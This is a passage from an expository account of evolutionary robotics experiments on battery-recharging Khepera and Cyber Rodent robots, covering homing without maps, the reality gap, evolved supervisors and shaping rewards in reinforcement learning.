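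Finding the charger without the lamp would be clearer evidence of a stored map. A robot that tracked its position from its own movements could have driven to the corner in the dark, but this one circled. The test is somewhat harsh, since the lamp had been on throughout the robot's evolution and nothing had favoured controllers that could manage without it. It still shows that the robot had no usable record of where the charger was. Floreano and Mondada report that when they moved the lamp to another corner, the robot drove to the lamp and stayed near it until its battery was empty.

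Another attempt to find the map also failed. Floreano and Mondada report in a footnote that they disconnected the wheels, left the recurrent connections working, and recorded the neurons for a few seconds at every location. All the neurons fell into cycles of activity unrelated to the robot's position, heading or charge. The clear contours therefore appeared only when the recurrent signal was frozen, which never happens while the robot is driving. But a stationary robot is also in an unnatural state, so the cycles do not prove that v_h4 carried no information about position during a run.

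The damage done by cutting the recurrent connections is hard to interpret too. Suppose one neuron's activity is almost always 0.9, and it feeds another through a recurrent connection with a weight of 2. The connection then adds a nearly constant 1.8 to the second neuron's summed input. Cutting it removes that 1.8, which is like raising the second neuron's threshold. This could ruin the robot's driving even if the connection had never served as a memory. A cleaner test would have been to let the robot drive with the recurrent signal held at its average, as it was in the contour measurements.

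There is better evidence that the robot's past affected its actions. From a few positions, it missed the charger when it started from rest but reached it when it was already moving. The surroundings were the same, so the difference must have come from what had happened just before. That rules out a pure reflex, but a memory of a few steps is much less than a map.

Avoiding the charging corner with a full battery and driving there with a low one does not require a map either. In Brussels, Steels used a formula that steered his robot more strongly toward the lamp as its battery emptied, without representing the robot's position.

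### Homing without hidden neurons

Homing can evolve in a much simpler network. Researchers at the University of Edinburgh evolved exploration and homing on a Khepera robot with a perceptron, a network that links the sensors directly to the motors. The network had no recurrent connections and received no explicit signal of elapsed time. The robot encoded time through the shape of its surroundings as its sensors detected them.

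The size of an arena can serve as a clock. In Lausanne the Khepera covered about 3 centimetres per step. By rough arithmetic, allowing for its own width, it needed about 11 steps to cross the shorter side of the arena and 13 to cross the longer one. Four crossings, two each way, took about 48 steps, and a full battery lasted 50. A robot that turned by a suitable angle at each wall could therefore reach the charging corner at the end of every fourth crossing, just before its battery ran out. It would appear to be timing its returns even if it had no battery sensor.

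The Lausanne robot made three or four turns before it headed home, which is roughly what such a routine would produce. But it can't have relied on the arena's shape alone, because it took opposite paths from the same starting points depending on whether its battery charge was high or low.

The perceptron refutes the general assumption that exploration and homing need a complicated controller, but not the Lausanne result, partly because the two networks had different information. The Lausanne battery reading fell by a fiftieth of a full charge at every step, so it was an exact clock that restarted at each visit to the charger. The perceptron had no such signal. Even if the two tasks had been identical, the perceptron experiment would have shown only that a simple controller was sufficient, and evolution does not always produce the simplest one.

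The same logic applies to animals. Floreano and Urzelai describe experiments in which Orazio Miglino and Henrik Lund evolved Khepera robots in the conditions that other scientists had used to study how rats find their way to a learned location. Many researchers believed that the rats reasoned in complex ways about the geometry of the enclosure. The evolved robots performed as well as the rats by using simple sequences of movements. Because of the layout of long and short walls, certain rotations made a robot likely to end up at the target wherever it had started.

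Floreano and Urzelai caution against concluding that rats do the same. The robots show only that the rats' performance has another possible explanation, so anyone who favours the more complex one needs further evidence. Similarly, a fair reading of the perceptron result is that the Lausanne robot's performance might be explained without a map, so anyone who claims it used one needs further evidence.

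### Noise and the reality gap

Seth's replication provides a more direct test because it used the same task and the same type of network. Some of his robots reached the charger with hardly any homing ability. He evolved them in simulation, which is far faster than using a real robot, but controllers evolved in simulation often perform worse on a real one, a loss that researchers call the reality gap.

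The gap arises because every simulation is wrong in some details, and evolution favours any controller that benefits from the errors. Godzik, Schoenauer and Sebag (2003) give an extreme example in *Evolving Symbolic Controllers*. Their simulated Khepera had no inertia, and they scored it for driving fast and straight without hitting anything. In half of their first runs with one type of controller, the robots evolved to switch between full speed forwards and full speed backwards. This earned the best possible score, and the robot avoided every obstacle because it stayed in nearly the same place. A real robot has inertia and could not reverse instantly. The researchers changed the scoring formula so that only forward movement counted.

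A common remedy is to add random errors to the simulation. In their survey *Evolutionary Robotics*, Meyer, Husbands and Harvey (1998) report that controllers from one early Khepera simulator worked best on the real robot when the simulated noise was about as large as the real noise. They also describe a Lego robot whose controllers did their job well in the real world even though its paths differed significantly from the simulated ones.

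Seth followed the roboticist Nick Jakobi's method of adding noise to a simulation. The designer lists the features of the world that the behaviour should rely on, such as how the light sensors respond to a distant lamp, and simulates them with random errors so that the controller tolerates small inaccuracies. The designer then makes everything else in the simulation so unreliable that no successful controller can depend on it.

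In the high-noise condition, Seth added errors to the sensor readings and to the robot's position, heading and rate of turning. When the robot hit a wall, the program moved it a short random distance and gave it a new heading and speed. Between trials, the program also changed the size of the arena, the radius of the charging area, the sensors' field of view and the background light. Each controller had twelve trials, so it could not score well by suiting only one layout. In the low-noise condition, nothing changed between trials and very little varied within them.

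### What the two kinds of robot had evolved

Seth analysed six robots from each condition. In the normal arena they were hard to tell apart, because both kinds returned repeatedly to the charging area and their paths were not obviously different. The differences appeared when he removed the light or the charging area. Similar tests on the Lausanne robot allow a comparison:

| Change to the arena | Lausanne robot | High-noise robots | Low-noise robots |
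|---|---|---|---|
| Lamp off | Drove and turned as usual, then circled | Started off fairly straight, then circled | Kept to their usual pattern |
| Charger out of action | Circled over the black floor until the battery was empty | Drove to the corner and searched around it | Kept to their usual pattern |
| Walls removed | No result reported | The one tested did worse than usual, but could still turn and sometimes returned more than once | The one tested could not turn and reached the charger once |

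The charger tests differed slightly. The Lausanne researchers left the black paint in place but stopped it from recharging the battery, whereas Seth removed the paint.

To see which signals affected the networks, Seth fed short bursts of activity into selected inputs and recorded how the hidden neurons responded. More hidden neurons reacted to the light and battery inputs in the high-noise robots than in the low-noise robots, and both differences were statistically significant. The low-noise robots seemed to rely more on the infrared sensors that detect walls, but that difference was not significant. Without walls, their hidden neurons were almost inactive.

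Both kinds of robot had the same network, including the battery input, and the same fitness function. But the low-noise robots had evolved in surroundings so predictable that they could largely ignore the battery reading, which an engineer would not have expected from the wiring alone.

Seth's high-noise controllers also worked without adjustment on real Kheperas, in a makeshift arena with wooden walls and a torch at one corner. The robots followed paths much like the simulated ones, apart from very occasional collisions, from which they usually recovered. When he changed the light or the charging area, they circled and searched as they had in simulation. The low-noise controllers did not transfer successfully, as one would expect of a routine that suits one exact arena, since small errors in each turn soon take the robot off course.

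Evolution needed fewer generations with high noise. Seth speculates informally that the noise made the simple routine useless, so the population could not get stuck on it. He changed many kinds of noise at once, so the experiment does not show which of them mattered. Varying the size of the arena is an obvious candidate, because it directly disrupts any routine that uses the walls to keep time.

The Lausanne robot resembles the high-noise robots in both tests the researchers ran on it. This makes sense because it evolved on a real floor, with friction and unreliable sensors. Seth notes the resemblance but draws a different conclusion about the controller. In his account, which requires no map, the high-noise robots used the light to navigate to the charging area and could act on an internal state influenced by the remaining charge.

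Seth's explanation is the simpler of the two and fits the main findings from Lausanne, including the circling in the dark, the contours around the lamp and the different paths with full and low batteries. That makes it the better working assumption, although two networks can respond similarly to two changes and still work differently.

### When loitering scores almost as well

Godzik and colleagues found a similar ambiguity in a harder simulated version of the homing task. They moved the charger and its light to a random place for each trial and left out the sensor that detected the black floor. A full battery lasted 285 steps, and recharging took 100 steps instead of happening instantly. The robots again scored points for driving fast, but only away from the charger.

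The researchers compared several types of controller, with ten runs of each. In the most successful type, the network chose at each step among four behaviours that had evolved separately (avoiding obstacles, following light, stopping and sweeping the area) instead of setting the wheel speeds itself. All the robots of this type explored until their charge was dangerously low, headed for the light and stayed there until the battery was full. Most of the robots whose networks set the wheel speeds directly seemed to use a much cruder strategy, staying close to the charger and entering it at random.

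The scores barely reflect this difference. The best supervisors averaged 6,442 points, against 6,044 for networks that set the wheel speeds directly. A robot that never recharged could score about 3,200. Loitering near the charger earned nearly as many points as well-timed homing, so anyone comparing only the scores might have mistaken the direct-control networks for slightly less skilful navigators.

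The supervisors almost never used the light-following behaviour. Instead, when the light came into view, they selected "stop", which had evolved to make the robot spin on the spot, and then used obstacle avoidance to drive to the charger. Godzik and colleagues found that light following was slower, and speed was crucial to the score.

Calling v_h4 a "battery monitor" or a "map" could be just as misleading. Floreano and Mondada recorded when and where that neuron was active, but they do not report silencing it alone to see whether the robot could still find the charger.

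## What happened when the arena or the job changed?

The best Lausanne robot, from generation 240, evolved in a single empty arena where the lamp always stood over the charger. Floreano later tested it with the charger disabled and again with the lamp moved. The robot ran out of energy both times.

### A lamp that stood for the charger

In the first test, Floreano started the robot in the centre of the arena with its battery almost empty, and the black floor no longer reset the battery. The robot drove to the black corner as usual and explored it thoroughly until its charge ran out. In the second test, he moved the lamp to a neighbouring corner but left the charger where it was. The robot drove to the lamp and stayed near it until its battery was empty.

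In the original arena, the light and the charger were in the same place, so selection could not favour driving to one over driving to the other. When Floreano separated them, the robot followed the light, which had become a cue for the charger. Floreano writes that the robot had learned this association, but evolution had built it into the robot's weights, which never changed while the robot was driving.

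The robot moved in wider loops around the misplaced lamp than on the dead charger. Floreano thinks the robot was probably looking for the black surface. A more cautious explanation is that the floor sensor gave different readings in the two places, and the network had evolved to produce a different movement for each reading.

The robot's evolution helps explain its behaviour on the dead charger. During evolution, the battery jumped to full as soon as the robot reached the black floor, so the network hardly ever received "black floor" and "low battery" signals together. Selection had therefore not favoured controllers that responded sensibly to the combination, for instance by leaving to search elsewhere.

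The robot also had very little time to correct a mistake. Returning at the last moment worked well in the original arena, where it normally reached the charger with one to five steps of charge left, enough to travel 15 centimetres at most. But the edge of the real charger was more than 30 centimetres from the corner with the misplaced lamp. A robot that reached the lamp with the same reserve would have run out of power on the way to the charger, even if it recognised its error at once.

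### Evolving again with the lamp elsewhere

Floreano next tested whether further evolution could repair the behaviour. He took all 100 controllers from generation 240 and moved the lamp to each of the other three corners in turn. For each position, he ran 80 more generations with the same settings.

The scores dropped at first, though not dramatically. Floreano suggests that some controllers that had been mediocre in the original arena happened to suit the new one. With the lamp in either of the corners next to the charger, a controller matched the best of the original run after about 20 generations. At roughly an hour per generation, that is less than a day, compared with about 250 hours for the original run.

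Recovery was much faster with the lamp in the corner diagonally opposite the charger than in a neighbouring corner. With the lamp diagonally opposite, a robot can reverse its old response and drive away from the light when its charge is low, which may require changes to only a few weights. With the lamp in a neighbouring corner, the robot has to drive at an angle to the light, so more weights must change. Floreano describes these changes as reversing or rotating the robot's internal map of the world. His later overview with Mondada describes them as rotations of the mapping from sensors to actions, which does not require the robot to have a map of the arena.

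Only the best controllers recovered so quickly with the lamp in the opposite corner. The population's average score fell and recovered at the same rate as in the other two arenas. Floreano had expected this, because reversing the response helps only controllers that had the right response before the lamp moved.

In a final run, Floreano put the lamp back over the charger. He started from one of the populations that had adapted to a neighbouring corner and let it evolve for 30 generations. The best and average scores dropped only slightly at the start. The population had kept much of what it had evolved in the original arena, even after 80 generations in a different one.

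No single robot adapted in any of these runs. The controller that followed the misplaced lamp would have kept following it, and evolution recovered by replacing it with others. Floreano and Mondada distinguish between a single controller, which copes with a change if its network responds to features that stay the same, and a population, which copes because its members differ.

A population's ability to adapt is of little use to someone who owns one robot, because 20 generations of 100 controllers take 2,000 trials, and many of them end with an empty battery. Empty batteries barely delayed the researchers because they simulated the battery. With the Khepera's real battery, 20 generations would take about six months, based on their earlier estimate of six years for the original run.

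A population can also lose its ability to adapt. Selection copies the controllers with the highest scores, so the population becomes more uniform, and mutation maintains only variants close to the best one. Floreano argues that the population of generation 240 could adapt because it had not yet converged, since its average score was still rising. After 80 more generations it probably had less variety. He points out that the average did not rise during the 30 generations back in the original arena.

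That last observation is weak evidence, because the average had fallen so little that there was not much to regain. Floreano also does not report measuring variety directly. A better test would have been to move the lamp repeatedly and check whether each recovery took longer than the last. Still, selection needs some variety to work, though Floreano and Mondada add that too much prevents a population from settling on a stable solution. They also doubt that this method could keep a population adapting indefinitely.

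### Obstacles between the robot and the charger

Moving the lamp changed the robot's destination but put nothing in its way. In the original homing paper, Floreano and Mondada also report trials with small round obstacles made of the same material as the walls. When these were present from the first generation, the robots never evolved to reach the charger regularly.

The researchers then tried a more gradual approach, adding the obstacles only after the robots had evolved to find the charger in an empty arena. This experiment lasted almost 1,000 hours, about four times as long as the original run. The robots adapted somewhat, but even the best could reach the charger from only a very few starting positions. Floreano and Mondada acknowledged that this cast serious doubt on how well their method would work in harsher surroundings.

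The researchers do not explain why the obstacles caused so much trouble, but the original experiment points to two likely reasons. Evolution depended on early robots crossing the charger by accident, and obstacles make such crossings rarer. Obstacles also force detours, and the robot in the empty arena began to head home with only about a third of its charge left. That was enough for roughly 50 centimetres, so a long detour could have drained its battery before it reached the charger.

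In their simulated version of the task, Godzik and colleagues found that evolution can cope with obstacles under easier conditions. They took the 40 best controllers evolved in an empty arena and added obstacles. None could reach the charger when an obstacle was in the way. But new controllers evolved with the obstacles present from the start scored only slightly lower than controllers in the empty arena.

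The simulation allowed far more testing. Each controller had ten trials from random starting positions, so a single unlucky start mattered less. A run tested 150 new controllers in each of 250 generations, or about 375,000 trials, in one to three hours. The original Lausanne run tested 24,000 controllers once each in ten days. The failure in Lausanne may therefore be due more to how little testing a real robot allows than to any general limit on evolved homing.

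### Connections that change while the robot is driving

Floreano and Mondada proposed that robots should learn during their lives, for example by reinforcement learning. A controller with fixed weights is scored on only one set of weights, but one that learns tries many sets in a single life and can earn points even if its starting weights are slightly wrong. Fitness therefore rises more gradually as the starting weights improve, which makes it easier for selection to find good ones.

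Learning had already helped creatures that needed energy to survive, but only in simulation. Floreano and Urzelai, in *Evolution and Learning in Autonomous Robotic Agents*, describe an experiment by Ackley and Littman in a grid world with food and predators. Creatures that ran out of energy died, and those that stored enough could reproduce. Each creature had one neural network that chose its actions and another that rated its situation. Evolution set the starting weights of both, and the ratings served as rewards for training the first network during the creature's life. Populations that both evolved and learned outlasted those that did only one, and survived for more than 3,000 generations. For the first 600 generations, creatures were born unable to reach food and had to learn how.

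Later generations could find food from birth. Learning takes time, so selection favours creatures born with a skill they would otherwise have to learn. A drawback of this arrangement is that the population can lose some of its ability to adjust as the skill becomes inborn. This process is part of what biologists call the Baldwin effect.

The Lausanne researchers tried to avoid it by leaving the weights out of the genes. In their version, every controller begins life with small random weights, and its genes specify how each weight should change. The simplest of the four available rules is

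change in weight = learning rate × (1 − w) × x × y,

where w is the current weight, x is the activity of the neuron that sends the signal, and y is the activity of the neuron that receives it. If w is 0.1, x is 0.8, y is 0.5 and the learning rate is 0.3, the weight grows by about 0.11 in one step. This is a form of Hebb's rule, which strengthens a connection between two neurons that are active together. The other three rules can also weaken connections. One of them simplifies to learning rate × y × (x − w), which pulls the weight towards the sender's activity whenever the receiver is active.

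The researchers first tested this method in the corridor, using a Khepera whose network had only three neurons and 27 connections. In three runs, the best score reached its maximum by about generation 50, almost twice as fast as with fixed weights. The robot that Floreano and Urzelai describe in detail first moved back and forth, found a wall within about two seconds, and then followed it. Its weights kept changing even after its driving became steady. But nothing in the corridor changed, and the researchers acknowledge that evolution with fixed weights had found equally good solutions there.

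Floreano and Urzelai then set a harder task in *Evolutionary Robots with On-line Self-Organization and Behavioral Fitness*. A Khepera with a simple camera had to cross a black area at one end of an arena to switch on a lamp at the other end, then drive to the lamp and stay there. Its score was the share of 500 steps it spent under the lit lamp. Controllers with changing weights reached about 0.6, compared with 0.5 for fixed weights. They also matched the best fixed-weight score after 40 generations, which had taken the fixed-weight controllers more than 100. Controllers whose weights varied at random scored only 0.1 to 0.2, so variation alone did not account for the improvement.

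The researchers also moved controllers evolved for the Khepera to a Koala, a larger robot with six wheels and different sensors. The adaptive controllers, whose weights change, still drove to the switch and then to the lamp. Those with fixed weights went in spirals and sometimes got stuck against a wall. Floreano and Urzelai write that the move did not affect the adaptive controllers' performance, but the examples they show averaged 0.50 on the Khepera and 0.32 on the Koala. The average for the fixed-weight examples fell from 0.30 to 0.07. The comparison is rough because the arenas also differed, but the adaptive controllers evidently coped much better.

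By contrast, in Floreano and Mondada's corridor task, a population with fixed weights needed about 30 more generations of evolution on the Koala to regain the scores it had reached on the Khepera.

None of these robots had a battery to manage, so the results do not show whether evolved rules would have saved the robot that followed the misplaced lamp. They might not have, because the rules change a weight according to the activity of the two neurons it connects, without any signal for success or failure. A robot that reached the lamp and found no charger could not detect the failure unless it had evolved to use its battery reading as that signal. Floreano and Urzelai avoid calling the process learning because they had no evidence that the robots acquired and stored new skills.

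Weights that keep changing can also drift. Godzik (2005), in *Approches évolutionnaires pour la robotique modulaire et anticipatoire*, studied a related design in which a fixed network continually trains the network that drives the robot. The robots had to adjust to walls of different colours. They did fairly well over the length of the trials used to select them during evolution, but their behaviour very often deteriorated when Godzik let them run longer. This would be a serious weakness in a robot meant to keep itself charged for months, although Godzik did not test the design on recharging.

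### Recharging while collecting objects

The Lausanne group had more direct success with recharging when they divided the controller into modules, each responsible for one behaviour. Floreano and Urzelai describe an experiment on a real Khepera with a simulated battery that lasted 40 to 60 seconds, depending on how hard the motors worked. A recharge took 5 seconds, so the robot had to wait at the charger.

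The first version had four modules:

- **Wander** moved the robot around the arena.
- **Follow-Light** steered it towards the lamp over the charger.
- **Recharge** stopped the motors until the battery was full.
- **Obstacle-Avoidance** turned it away from walls and objects.

The researchers trained the wandering and obstacle-avoidance modules by reinforcement learning before evolution began. Each module had a small network that determined when the module would try to take control, and an active module could suppress others. Evolution set only these small networks and the links between modules.

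The score was the three-part corridor formula for driving fast, straight and clear of walls, added up over at most 200 steps. The battery lasted about half that long, and a robot that never recharged could score no more than about 0.55. After only 20 generations, some robots were exploring the arena and returning to the charger before their batteries ran out.

The original homing robots needed at least 150 generations to reach their best performance, but they also had to evolve much more. Here the designers supplied both the way to the charger and the rule for staying until the battery was full, and the robots had to evolve when to use them. Floreano and Mondada write in their overview that evolving with higher-level building blocks can produce complex controllers very quickly but limits what evolution can discover.

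The researchers then changed the job by fitting a gripper to the robot and adding three modules for identifying, grasping and releasing small objects. They protected the old genes from mutation and crossover to preserve the recharging behaviour while the new modules evolved. A robot earned an extra half point for each object it grasped and another for releasing it outside the arena. After a few generations, the best robots collected objects and recharged when necessary. A robot could deliver at most five objects in the time allowed, with one recharge.

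This goes further than the group's earlier gripper experiment, in which the robot had no battery reading. It does not fully test whether rewarding a robot only for its job leads it to recharge, because these robots could already recharge before they received the gripper, and their score still included points for driving well.

Floreano and Urzelai also replaced the 10-millimetre-wide objects with 25-millimetre-wide ones, which the robot often mistook for walls. Its identification module could check each classification by lowering the gripper and testing whether the object interrupted a beam of light between the jaws. The module used the result as a reward and adjusted quickly to the new size during the robot's life, without further evolution. The researchers did not report a similar test of recharging, such as moving the lamp, and the light-following module had no learning mechanism that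 could have corrected any resulting errors.

### Supervisors in a larger arena

Godzik and colleagues used two types of supervisor, both of which picked a ready-made behaviour at each step of the simulated recharging task. One type picked from behaviours they had evolved using wheel speeds, and the other from behaviours they had evolved using simple moves (forward, left or right, each with its own speed or angle). They also evolved controllers that set the wheel speeds or chose the simple moves without a supervisor.

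The researchers then tested the evolved controllers in an arena three times larger. In a separate test, they kept the original arena but halved the charging speed, which had the same effect as doubling the battery's drain rate.

| What the network controls | Average best score in the original arena | Initial loss in the larger arena | After further evolution there | With the slower charger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
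| Wheel speeds | 6,044 | A few per cent | Recovered in 100 generations | None survived |
| Simple moves | 5,902 | About 10 per cent | Recovered in 150 generations, then improved | Survived in half the trials |
| Behaviours built from wheel speeds | 5,845 | More than 20 per cent | Did not recover | Most failed to reach the charger |
| Behaviours built from simple moves | 6,442 | About 12.5 per cent | Recovered half the loss | Stayed until fully charged |

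The supervisors, the most successful type in the original arena, did worse than the cruder direct controllers in the larger one. The direct controllers mostly stayed near the charger, so the distance to the far wall hardly affected them. The supervisors roamed further, and the charge at which they had safely turned back in the small arena was too low for the longer return trip. A fixed threshold written by an engineer would fail for the same reason.

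The slower charger had the opposite effect. Supervisors that used behaviours built from simple moves waited until the battery was full, however long it took. The direct controllers never stopped on the charger, so their brief visits no longer supplied enough energy. How well a controller copes with a change therefore depends on which features of its surroundings its strategy relies on.

The larger arena also provides better evidence for Floreano's point about variety. The best supervisors regained only half of their lost score through further evolution, but new supervisors that evolved in the large arena from the start easily reached about 6,400 points. The design could therefore handle the task, and the existing populations seem to have become stuck on solutions that suited the small arena. Seth had avoided this problem by varying the size of the arena during evolution.

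A designer who relies on ready-made behaviours has to guess which ones will be useful. Godzik and colleagues therefore added four unhelpful behaviours to the supervisors' original set: moving at random, avoiding light, crashing into the nearest wall and staying close to walls. Scores were lower at first, but after 150 generations they were almost the same as with the original set. Even with five copies of each unhelpful behaviour, 20 in all, the results were only slightly worse. At least in this task, a designer can include too many behaviours without making the results much worse.

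### A supervisor on a real robot

Godzik also describes an experiment that combined recharging with collecting objects and ended with a trial on a real Khepera. The robot had to pick up cylinders and drop them outside the arena, and its simulated battery lasted little more than one delivery. All four corners had charging areas, but no lamp marked them.

A network that controlled the wheels and gripper directly could not evolve to both deliver cylinders and recharge. To recharge, the robot had to stay close to the walls, but most of the cylinders were in the middle of the arena. At best, a robot delivered one cylinder and then failed to recharge in time to deliver another.

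Godzik therefore evolved the two behaviours separately. The collecting behaviour ignored the battery. The recharging behaviour drove the robot to a wall and then along it until the floor sensor detected a charging area, which was the most effective method evolution found without a lamp. A supervisor needed only the battery level to switch between the two behaviours.

The evolution took place in simulation, and students at the École Polytechnique, a French engineering school, helped transfer the result to the Khepera. They had trouble matching the simulated sensors to the real ones, because a change in daylight between sessions could spoil the calibration. The shell on the newer version of the robot also prevented them from pointing a sensor at the floor, so someone watched the robot and pressed a key whenever it reached a black corner. Godzik calls the results satisfactory but gives no figures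 for deliveries or recharges.

The supervisor needed a memory. A network without recurrent connections switched behaviours at a single battery level. The robot would charge to just above that level and leave, but its battery would drop below the level almost immediately and it would turn back, so it hovered at the edge of the charging area. With recurrent connections, the supervisor evolved two separate levels, a low one for going to charge and a higher one for returning to work. Thermostats also use two levels, to avoid switching a heater on and off every few seconds.

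## What did the Cyber Rodent robots learn, and what did they inherit?

The Cyber Rodents learned most of their driving by reinforcement. Capturing a battery pack earned a robot a numerical reward, and it came to repeat the movements that led to the reward. The Lausanne robots whose connections changed as they drove had no such signal to mark a change as good or bad. Evolution set the conditions for the Cyber Rodents' learning, such as how quickly a robot revised its estimates and which sights counted as promising.

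### The robot and the project

The Cyber Rodent is 22 centimetres long, four times the length of a Khepera, and weighs 1.75 kilograms. Elfwing's doctoral thesis from the project, *Embodied Evolution of Learning Ability* (2007), describes the robot as having two wheels, a top speed of 1.3 metres per second, a wide-angle camera, infrared distance sensors and a magnetic jaw. Battery packs with coloured lights on top stand on the floor, and the robot recharges its internal battery by driving up to one and latching on with its jaw.

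An infrared port lets two robots exchange data at close range. The researchers call this mating, because the data are "genes", numbers that specify part of a robot's controller. The exchange produces new software but no new hardware. At the time of the thesis, the project had four robots.

In most reinforcement learning, an engineer decides what earns a reward. No one did this for animals, and the project aimed to study where their rewards came from. In an early account, Doya argues that feelings such as hunger and pain promote survival, while others, such as sexual drive and love, support reproduction. The project therefore gave robots the same two constraints, self-preservation and self-reproduction, to see what rewards would evolve.

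MIT Technology Review's *I, Rodent* (2004) describes a visit to the laboratory in Okinawa. Some robots were collecting batteries and two were circling each other, but another sat still. Doya called it lazy, because it spent no energy on earning rewards.

### Learning to approach a battery pack

Doya describes an early experiment in which a robot began by sending random commands to its wheels. It received a reward whenever it caught a battery pack and recharged. It gradually learned to drive straight to the nearest pack by linking rewards to the camera images and wheel commands that came before them.

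Most of Elfwing's experiments used a learning rule called Sarsa, after the sequence it works on (state, action, reward, state, action). If Q(s, a) is the value estimate for taking action a in state s, the correction after each step is:

new Q(s, a) = Q(s, a) + α × [r + γ × Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

Here r is the reward, s′ and a′ are the next state and action, α is the learning rate and γ is the discount rate. While the Cyber Rodent forages, its state is mainly the distance and angle to a visible battery pack. Both vary continuously, so the program covers them with overlapping grids, and similar states share part of their value estimates.

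Learning is slow when only the capture earns a reward. Suppose a robot is 60 centimetres from a pack and needs three steps to capture it, with α = 0.1, γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 for the capture and all estimates starting at zero. The first capture raises the estimate for the last step to 0.1 and leaves the other two at zero. The second capture raises the estimate for the middle step to 0.009. The estimate for the first step stays at zero until the third capture, which raises it to less than 0.001.

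One remedy is to have each correction also update the estimates for earlier steps. The program keeps a fading record of recent steps, known as an eligibility trace, and the setting λ controls how fast it fades. With λ = 0.5, the first capture would raise the three estimates to about 0.02, 0.045 and 0.1.

Another setting, the temperature τ, controls exploration. The program chooses each action with a probability proportional to e^(Q/τ), where Q is its estimate for that action. If two actions have estimates of 0.5 and 0.4, the program picks the one with the higher estimate about 73 per cent of the time at a temperature of 0.1, and almost always at 0.01.

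These meta-parameters are hard to choose by hand, and they interact. As an example, Elfwing cites the group's 2004 conclusion that two robots could learn to mate only if the program made them repeat each action for several steps. Elfwing calls that conclusion premature because robots later learned to mate without this restriction, after the researchers changed the learning rule and divided the sensor readings more finely.

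In the early experiment that Doya describes, evolution set each simulated robot's learning rate and how much it explored. Each robot first had time to learn, and its score was the number of battery packs it then captured. The best robots passed on their settings, with crossover and mutation, but not what they had learned. Doya reports that the evolved settings also helped real robots learn to capture packs.

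### Inheriting a sense of what is promising

A shaping reward is an extra reward for progress towards a distant goal, and a badly designed one can teach the wrong behaviour. Elfwing recounts an experiment by Randløv and Alstrøm, whose program learned to ride a simulated bicycle to a target. The program earned a bonus for moving towards the target but received no penalty for moving away. At first it learned to ride in tiny circles near the start, collecting the bonus on each lap.

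Ng, Harada and Russell proved in 1999 that one kind of shaping reward avoids this trap. The designer gives every state s a number Φ(s), its potential, and the extra reward for moving from s to s′ is

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

For example, suppose the potential is 0.2 when the robot is 60 centimetres from a battery pack, 0.5 at 40 and 0.8 at 20. Capturing the pack ends the attempt, and the potential is then zero. The other settings are the same as before.

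| Step | Reward without shaping | New estimate | Shaping reward F | Total reward | New estimate with shaping |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 cm to 40 cm | 0 | 0 | 0.9 × 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.025 |
| 40 cm to 20 cm | 0 | 0 | 0.9 × 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.22 | 0.22 | 0.022 |
| 20 cm to capture | 1 | 0.1 | 0.9 × 0 − 0.8 = −0.80 | 0.20 | 0.020 |
| Turning back, 40 cm to 60 cm | 0 | 0 | 0.9 × 0.2 − 0.5 = −0.32 | −0.32 | −0.032 |

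With shaping, a single approach to a battery pack improves the estimates for all three steps. A robot that turns back also learns immediately that turning back was a mistake, even if it has never captured a pack.

Driving in circles no longer produces a net gain. Going from 60 centimetres to 40 and back gives rewards of 0.25 and then −0.32, which total 0.25 − 0.9 × 0.32 = −0.038 after the second is discounted. Shaping also doesn't change which route is best. The direct approach is worth 0.81 without shaping (the capture reward discounted over two steps) and 0.61 with it. The 0.2 difference is the potential of the starting point, and every other route from that point loses the same amount.

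The proof doesn't specify which potentials a designer should choose, so Elfwing evolved them by making the numbers that define Φ part of each robot's genes.

Wiewiora showed, in a result Elfwing cites, that learning with a shaping reward is equivalent to learning without one but starting from the estimates Q(s, a) = Φ(s) instead of zero. In the example, the robot would start with an estimate of 0.5 for any action taken 40 centimetres from a pack. An evolved potential therefore acts as an inherited first guess at how good each view is. The guess is the same for every wheel command, so the robot still has to learn which commands will bring it closer to the pack.

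### Evolving the choice between behaviours

The group built up its evolutionary experiments in stages. The first to evolve recharging, in 2005, involved no learning during a robot's life. The researchers had already used reinforcement learning to train a set of basic behaviours separately. A small network with evolved weights then chose among these behaviours based on what the robot could see and how much charge it had. When the robot captured a battery pack, the network also determined how long to recharge.

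Recharge time evolved in the Cyber Rodent experiment, unlike in the Lausanne homing experiment, where the simulated battery refilled instantly. Fitness was the number of battery packs a robot captured in its lifetime. This may favour short recharges, because a robot that leaves a pack early has more time to reach the next one, as long as its battery lasts.

The experiment used embodied evolution, in which the robots themselves exchange genes when they meet. Watson, Ficici and Pollack introduced the method with eight small robots that evolved to drive towards a light. Each robot carried one controller with only four weights and drew its power from an electrified floor. Eight controllers is a very small population, and the Cyber Rodent project had even fewer robots.

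Elfwing and colleagues solved this problem with virtual agents, which were controllers that took turns driving a robot. Each robot stored a subpopulation of them. When two robots mated, the agents driving them exchanged genes and estimates of their own fitness. The program stored the genes of the best partner each agent had met.

In simulation, the researchers compared embodied evolution with centralised selection, in which one program compares all the scores and picks the parents. Centralised selection produced robots that captured more packs, while embodied evolution produced robots that mated more often, even though the fitness score did not count matings. Elfwing explains that a virtual agent that mates more often has more chances to spread its genes.

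After 40 generations in simulation, the researchers moved the controllers to three real robots and continued evolving them for about 10 more generations. Average fitness rose significantly on all three, so evolution on real hardware improved how the robots chose between behaviours and timed their recharging. The behaviours themselves were fixed, however, and much of the evolution had already happened in simulation.

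### Evolving the ability to learn

The next version restored learning during the robots' lifetimes and removed the fitness score. In *Darwinian embodied evolution of the learning ability for survival* (2007; published in a journal in 2011), Elfwing, Uchibe and Doya again used virtual agents that took turns controlling a few robots. Each agent started life unable to forage or mate and learned to do both using Sarsa with eligibility traces. It inherited the weights of the network that chose between foraging and mating, the meta-parameters, and the potentials for the shaping rewards.

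*Emergence of Polymorphic Mating Strategies in Robot Colonies* (Elfwing and Doya, 2014) describes the choosing network used in later work on mating. The network multiplies each of five inputs by an evolved weight and adds the results. If the sum is zero or less, the robot forages; otherwise, it tries to mate. The robot's charge and its distance from the nearest battery pack both affect the sum, so the charge at which it switches to foraging can depend on what it sees.

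When two robots mated, each virtual agent had a chance of producing offspring in its own subpopulation, without any agent calculating or communicating a fitness score. That chance rose with the agent's energy level. If the chance equalled the charge, a robot that mated 10 times with its battery at 80 per cent could expect 8 offspring, while one that mated 12 times at 50 per cent could expect 6.

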